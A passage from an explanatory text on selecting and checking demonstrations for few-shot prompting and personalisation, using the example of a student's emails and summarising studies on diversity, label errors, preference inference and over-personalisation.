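With dozens of examples, one fixed set can be chosen to represent the entire pool. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) first train a small model on all the examples and record each one's gradient, the direction in which training on that example would push the model's parameters. They then look for a set whose average gradient is as close as possible to the whole pool's. They add one example at a time, then try up to 32 swaps.

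With 128 examples in the prompt, this method raised average accuracy over nine datasets from 54.0% with random choice to 58.9% for Llama 3 70B, and from 53.2% to 58.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Two of the nine datasets accounted for most of each model's gain. On five commercial models, the gains were 1.3 to 2.3 points. With 1,024 examples, the advantage shrank on three of the four datasets tested, probably because a random sample that large already represents the pool well.

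The chosen sets also matched the mix of correct answers in the test data more closely than random sets did. A set that matches the mix includes many examples of a common kind and may include none of a rare kind, so it isn't necessarily diverse. A set that represents Ruth's pool would have two casual emails and two formal ones. That would suit a group of future emails similar to her past ones, but it is the wrong mix for a single formal request.

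### From right answers to preferences

A geography question mentions most of what its answer must include, so a program can check whether the examples cover those things. Ruth's request mentions her supervisor and a placement, but not the formal tone or direct opening she prefers. If a program chose examples to cover the words of her request, they would cover its subject but could miss all her preferences, so she would have to list those herself.

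Sentence embeddings can also be misleading as a measure of diversity. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026), a paper on finding relations between people, places and things in text, warns that they often capture irrelevant context and surface variation. Four emails about different subjects would count as diverse when measured by an embedding of meaning, even if Ruth had written them all in the same way.

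That combination may be just what she wants. A task example supplies pieces of an answer, whereas her emails have to reveal a taste that applies to many subjects. The learner with the smallest weights shows why varying the subject could help. Suppose every email in a set has a direct opening, which counts as 1, and the learner divides the credit between "Ruth wrote this" and the email's topic. If all the emails share a topic, each explanation gets 1/2, however many emails there are. The learner then predicts a directness of only 1/2 for an email on a new topic. If the n emails have n different topics, the weight on "Ruth wrote this" is

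n / (n + 1)

which is 0.8 for four emails. The same reasoning applies to recipient and length.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) gives an example of this failure in training. The model had to pick the odd one out of five foods, but in every training question the other four came from the same category, such as fruit, so it could succeed by choosing whatever wasn't fruit. On questions built around other categories, its accuracy was often about 20%, no better than guessing. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) calls this kind of limited training data "distributional narrowness". *Legal2LogicICL* (2026), on turning legal cases into logical formulas, notes a similar risk in prompts, where examples that are too alike may tie a model to details of particular cases.

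The evidence from personal writing is thinner. When Wang and colleagues took all five examples from the request's topic, drafts became harder to attribute to the author, though that set was also closer to the request. In Gupta and Ishihara's study, each of an author's reviews was about a different kind of product. Consistency of style among an author's examples was the most reliable predictor of successful imitation across the models. This fits varying the topic while keeping the style fixed, but the study had no single-topic sets for comparison. The measure may also explain part of the result, since a draft can be close to all the examples only if they are close to one another.

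For her reference request, Ruth could use her four formal emails, which cover different subjects and go to four different people, including her supervisor and a placement. Only email 5 apologises twice, so the model is less likely to treat the double apology as a habit. Ruth should also check that the four emails aren't all the same length.

### When every request is of the same kind

The argument for variety assumes that Ruth's preference stays the same across subjects, but it may not. *EXACT* (2026) describes a system that infers which attributes a user likes from their past choices between texts. For one user, the best attributes were creative, vivid and exclamatory for some prompts, and humorous, easy and old-fashioned for other prompts. Another user's best attributes changed from internet slang to formal language, although both sets included conciseness. These are individual cases inferred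 from few choices, but they suggest that varying the topic can change the preference too.

Variety also helps less if Ruth will use the model for only one kind of email, such as a weekly progress report to her supervisor. In the calculation above, the weights on "Ruth wrote this" and on the topic always add up to 1 for any topic in the set. A learner that has seen only progress reports would therefore predict her directness in the next one perfectly. It would be wrong about why she is direct, but this would never affect a draft.

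Four past reports would also show habits that an email about a heater can't, such as how much detail she gives about failed experiments and whether she ends with questions. Each unrelated email would replace a report that shows these habits. Among the tasks with right answers, GeoQuery is the closest parallel, because its examples had to supply specific pieces, and choosing them at random worked very badly.

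Even then, the reports should differ from one another in the ways that future reports will. If all four describe a good week, the model has no example of how Ruth tells her supervisor that an experiment has failed. She could choose one report from a good week, one from a bad week, a short one and a long one, and leave out the landlord.

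## Consistency: whether the demonstrations agree

A set of demonstrations is consistent if a single preference or rule could have produced all of them. Four progress reports can differ in length and in how good the news is and still follow one preference, such as putting the main result first. If one of them leaves the result until the last paragraph, the set is no longer consistent. The evidence on inconsistent sets comes mostly from artificial puzzles and sorting tasks, often with small models. The evidence on preferences that change with the context is newer and relies mainly on simulated users.

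### Consistent with which rule?

A set of demonstrations can be consistent or cohesive without being both. Ruth's eight emails differ in topic and tone, but they are consistent because they all follow her preference for a direct opening. Two emails to her supervisor about moving a meeting would be cohesive, with nearly the same embedding, but they would contradict each other on tone if one apologised twice and the other opened with a joke.

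Whether the demonstrations agree depends on which rules are allowed. A rule that listed every email separately would fit any set, so the rule has to be simple enough to apply to a new email. One way to measure disagreement is to find the smallest number of emails Ruth would have to remove for such a rule to fit the rest.

| Rule for Ruth's tone | Exceptions among the eight emails |
|---|---|
| The same tone for everyone | 4 |
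| One tone for each recipient | 1 (email 4 or email 5) |
| Formal when the reader could refuse a request, casual otherwise | 0 |

Emails 4 and 5 conflict under the rule about recipients, for several possible reasons. Ruth may have written email 4 in a hurry and regretted its tone, which would make it an error. She may have changed her mind, having been formal in her first month and relaxed since then. Or she may still write both ways, depending on whether she is asking for a favour, in which case neither email is wrong and the rule is too simple. The two emails look the same in every case, so a model can't tell from the texts alone which reason is true.

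### One bad example among eight

An ideal learner should cope easily with a single error. Suppose it starts out thinking two rules equally likely and expects one example in ten to be wrong, so each example favours one of the rules by 9 to 1. After three correct examples and one wrong one, the odds on the right rule are 9³ / 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. After seven correct examples and one wrong one, the odds are more than 500,000 to 1.

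Small language models do far worse, as Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) found in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. They used two tasks that a model can't do without examples. In one, operator induction, the prompt contains equations such as "8 ? 6 = 14", where the question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. The model has to work out which operation it is and apply it to two new numbers. To corrupt a set of examples, they recalculated one answer with a different operation, so a set of additions might include "7 ? 2 = 5".

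The other task uses invented words. In one prompt, "zandolex" means purple in three examples and blue in the corrupted one, and the model has to name the colour in a new phrase that begins with "zandolex".

The researchers tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Without examples, the models got 32% to 42% of the sums right, which is close to guessing, and 3% to 8% of the invented words. With four correct examples, they got 82% to 99% right on both tasks.

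Corrupting one example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and by up to 58 points in operator induction. Accuracy fell even when seven of the prompt's eight examples were correct and the models reasoned step by step before answering. When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in operator induction, the wrong answer matched the corrupted example's operation 81% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 71% on Llama-3.2-3B. Picking at random between the two wrong operations would give about 50%.

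The damage also depended on where the corrupted example stood in the prompt, although every example carried the same amount of evidence.

### Two rules inside the model

To find out where the models went wrong, Jiao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a layer's internal signals as input, to detect which operations appeared in the examples. With one corrupted example in the prompt, the probes detected both operations in the early and middle layers.

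They then converted each layer's signals into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. Early layers favoured no answer, and confidence appeared only near the end. In one comparison, when all the examples were correct, the right operation had a probability of 53% in the last layer shown and the wrong one had 0%. After the corruption, these became 39% and 22%. The researchers therefore describe two phases, in which the model first registers both rules and later fails to settle on the right one.

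They linked each phase to particular attention heads. Some heads in the early and middle layers gave too much weight to certain positions in the prompt, and their output changed sharply when the example there was corrupted, which could explain why position mattered. Other heads, in late layers, reduced their support for the correct rule after the corrupted example. Switching off a few heads of either kind raised accuracy on corrupted prompts by as much as 10% or 11% in relative terms, while switching off random heads lowered it. On Qwen3-4B, however, the gain was only about 1% to 2%, so these heads explain only part of the problem.

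A much larger model might be less affected by one odd example. Ruth's emails also vary in more ways than sums do, even when she is perfectly consistent. But she shouldn't assume that three good emails will offset a bad one.

### The dispute over wrong labels

An older result seems to contradict this. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models up to the size of GPT-3 examples with random labels, such as a positive film review marked "negative". Across classification and multiple-choice tasks, this lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores more, and so did using random English words as labels when the model had to predict the label directly. They concluded that examples mainly show a model which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to format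 an answer.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) objected that the averages hid large differences between tasks. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each additional 1% of labels that were wrong. Wrong labels did no harm on some datasets, but on one hate-speech dataset the gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels reached 80 points. Labels tended to matter least on tasks the model could barely do.

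How much random labels hurt also depends on how researchers choose the examples. Min and colleagues drew theirs at random. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) chose examples similar to the request, and random labels then clearly hurt performance on almost every dataset. A similar example probably influences the answer more, so an error in it does more damage.

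Flipped labels are a harder test than random ones because every example is wrong in the same way. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) found that small models mostly ignored flipped labels and large ones followed them. The accuracy of one large OpenAI model fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below chance. Instruction tuning made models more likely to keep to the labels' usual meanings. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested a newer small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on eight tasks. Its accuracy averaged 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. On film reviews, it followed the flipped labels only about half the time, so it applied neither the flipped nor the usual meanings consistently.

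Wrong labels still harm current systems. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) studied commercial models that choose from a list of options, using examples retrieved for their similarity to the request. When 30% of the examples in the pool had plausible but wrong labels, accuracy fell by 7.0 points on Jev, the main model in the study, and by an average of 12.6 points on six others. Four of those six did worse than with no examples. Accuracy fell most when the wrong labels all pointed to the same option.

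### Why both results can hold

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain the conflict by separating task recognition, which is working out which familiar task the examples belong to, from task learning, which is picking up a new rule from them. They isolated recognition by giving models random labels. They then isolated learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1, whose meaning a model could get only from the examples. Accuracy with random labels stayed about the same whatever the model's size or the number of examples, while accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose with both.

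The ideal learner from the start of this section shows why prior knowledge matters so much. Suppose there are two labels and the learner is 99% sure that "positive" has its usual meaning. Random labels are right about half the time, so a typical set of four has two right and two wrong, which cancel out and leave the learner 99% sure. Four flipped labels all count against the usual meaning and divide its odds by 9⁴, which lowers its probability to about 1.5%. A learner with no prior knowledge, as with the question mark in the sums, starts at 50% and is still there after two right examples and two wrong ones.

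Few-shot alignment uses both abilities. A model can already write a formal email, and one example may be enough for it to recognise that style. But it has to learn from Ruth's emails when she uses the style, and contradictions among them should do the most harm to that learning. This claim about contradictions is an inference from tasks with right answers. If her emails didn't show clearly when she writes formally, the model might fall back on its usual polite style for supervisors.

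Correct and consistent examples can mislead too. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that rewording the inputs of correct examples can lower accuracy, particularly on small models and hard tasks. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, confirmed that random labels do little harm but found that eight examples with the same label can do severe harm. In one task, models had to decide whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight examples had the label "cat", six base models with up to 8 billion parameters recognised at most 12% of the dogs, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B recognised 42% of the dogs when one of the eight labels was "dog", but none when all eight were "cat".

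By analogy, four formal emails might teach a model that Ruth always writes formally. That would suit her reference request but make her next note about pizza too formal.

### Checking a written description against several emails

Another way to deal with an odd demonstration is to write down the preference and check it against the rest of the set. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, present a system called PROSE that does this automatically:

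1. The model drafts a text for one of the user's old prompts.
2. It compares the draft with what the user wrote, revises a written description of the user's preferences, and drafts again. It repeats this up to five times, or until the description stops changing.
3. It breaks the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and scores each part against the user's other relevant texts, from −2 if a text contradicts it to 2 if a text clearly confirms it. It deletes any part whose average score is below a threshold.

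The model might infer from email 5 that Ruth apologises twice. If email 5 scores 2 and the other three formal emails score −1 each, the average is −0.25 and PROSE removes the habit. Her direct openings would score 2 every time, so PROSE would keep them.

PROSE builds on CIPHER, a method from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). CIPHER infers a description of a user's preferences from the user's edits to drafts, but doesn't repeatedly revise the description or check it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues adapted CIPHER to learn from demonstrations and compared the methods on emails and summaries. GPT-4o played the users, each with a fixed list of preferences, and gave five demonstrations per user. A model scored how well the drafts followed the true preferences. The table shows the average score across four models from 2024, scaled so that 0 is the score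 of a writing model told nothing about the user and 100 is the score of one given the true list.

| In the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| CIPHER's description | 40 |
| PROSE's description | 73 |
| Demonstrations | 84 |
| PROSE's description and demonstrations | 88 |

The paper reports a 33% improvement for PROSE over CIPHER. Much of it came from better-worded instructions, because a simple version of PROSE that worked like CIPHER was only 12 points behind the full one. Demonstrations alone beat PROSE's description on average, but the two worked best together. On GPT-4o, the combination scored about 9 points higher than demonstrations alone, and in a small test with 16 people, its drafts won 69.4% of comparisons with those from demonstrations alone.

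The check against other texts added less than two points. It mostly deleted harmless parts, such as "be concise and direct", which models tend to do anyway. The test also contained few real contradictions, because each simulated user followed the same list every time, so a person's emails would be a harder test.

They would also show a risk of averaging. Suppose PROSE infers "casual with her supervisor" from email 4, which scores 2, and then checks it against email 5, which scores −2. The average is 0, below every threshold the researchers used, so PROSE would delete a preference that is true whenever Ruth isn't asking for a favour. "Formal with her supervisor" would be deleted too, and the description would then contain nothing about how she writes to him.

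PROSE's benchmark avoids this problem because its demonstrations are, in effect, already split by context. In the earlier benchmark built for CIPHER, one user's preferences changed with the topic, and the system had to work out which applied. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues instead treated each topic as a separate user and told the system which user it was writing for.

### Knowing when a preference applies

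Without that help, models tend to apply preferences where they don't belong. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a user's profile, retrieved records of the user's earlier conversations, or both. The models brought personal details into unrelated questions, suggested a narrower range of options and agreed with the user too readily.

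Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, show that models often apply a user's preferences even when they can identify them as unsuitable for the task. In each test, the researchers gave a model several of a user's preferences and a writing task that suited only some of them. When asked only which preferences to apply, Gemma 4 31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones on one benchmark. When asked to write the text, it scored 9.44 out of 10 for how strongly the unsuitable preferences appeared.

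Asking for the decision and the text in a single prompt helped, but it made the decisions worse. The table shows Ministral 3 8B's results on the same benchmark. Higher is better in the middle column, and lower is better in the last.

| Method | Suitable preferences in the text (1–10) | Unsuitable preferences in the text (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the text | 7.05 | 9.33 |
| Decide and write in one prompt | 7.44 | 8.62 |
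| Decide in a separate prompt, then write | 8.31 | 2.71 |

This model rejected 84% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide whether to apply them, but 19% when it also had to write an answer. In the second case, its internal scores still separated suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well, but all the scores had shifted towards "apply". The shift appeared as soon as the prompt mentioned that an answer would follow. Reasoning models made the same kind of mistake.

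The preferences in these tests were mostly written statements, but in one dataset a model had to infer them from earlier conversations, which is closer to learning from demonstrations. Deciding separately helped less on that dataset, lowering the score for unsuitable preferences by 0.9 to 1.8 points on the ten-point scale. The habit may still explain some failures of few-shot prompting, such as the recipe email whose subject line GPT-4 wrote in capitals. GPT-4 might have answered correctly if asked whether capitals suited a recipe.

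### Remove, label or split

One way for Ruth to handle emails 4 and 5 is to remove one of them, which is right if it was an error. Bodner compared deleting examples with leaving them in under wrong labels, and deleting them lowered accuracy by about 13 points less. A wrong label does more harm because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer instead of just removing evidence. But those were known errors in a sorting task. If Ruth removes email 4 because it is the odd one out, and it was a normal email for its situation, the model loses its only example of how she writes to her supervisor when she isn't asking for a favour.

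If she has changed her mind, she should drop the older email, or at least put the newer one last. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models give more weight to labels closer to the request. The older email may still influence the model, however, and the best order varies between models.

When the tone depends on the context, Ruth can keep both emails and label each one by adding its context to the one-line prompt, which she wrote herself.

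| Email | Original prompt | Prompt with its context |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ask my supervisor about the comments on my chapter | Ask my supervisor three routine questions about the comments on my chapter |
| 5 | Ask my supervisor to move our meeting | Ask my supervisor for a favour he could refuse: moving our meeting |

Ruth's request needs the same kind of label, such as "Ask my supervisor for a favour he could refuse: a reference for a summer placement". Labels could also help in training, because DITTO would then reward the formal style under prompts that mention a favour. Results from Jang and colleagues suggest that a model uses a preference better when the prompt marks whether it applies, but the researchers marked stored preferences, not whole emails. To write the labels, Ruth also has to know why she changed her tone, because a wrong reason would teach the model a wrong rule.

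Splitting the emails into a casual set and a formal set removes the conflict from each prompt, much like training one adapter for each cluster of a user's writing. Ruth has to recognise the difference between the sets but doesn't have to explain it. However, each set has just four emails, and someone has to pick a set for every request. If they pick the wrong one, the whole draft will have the wrong tone, and no email in the prompt could correct it. A model could make the choice, but Ruth should ask for it in a separate prompt before asking for the draft.

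To decide between these options, she can ask whether she would write the odd email the same way today in the same situation. If so, it belongs in her pool, either with a label or in a set of its own.
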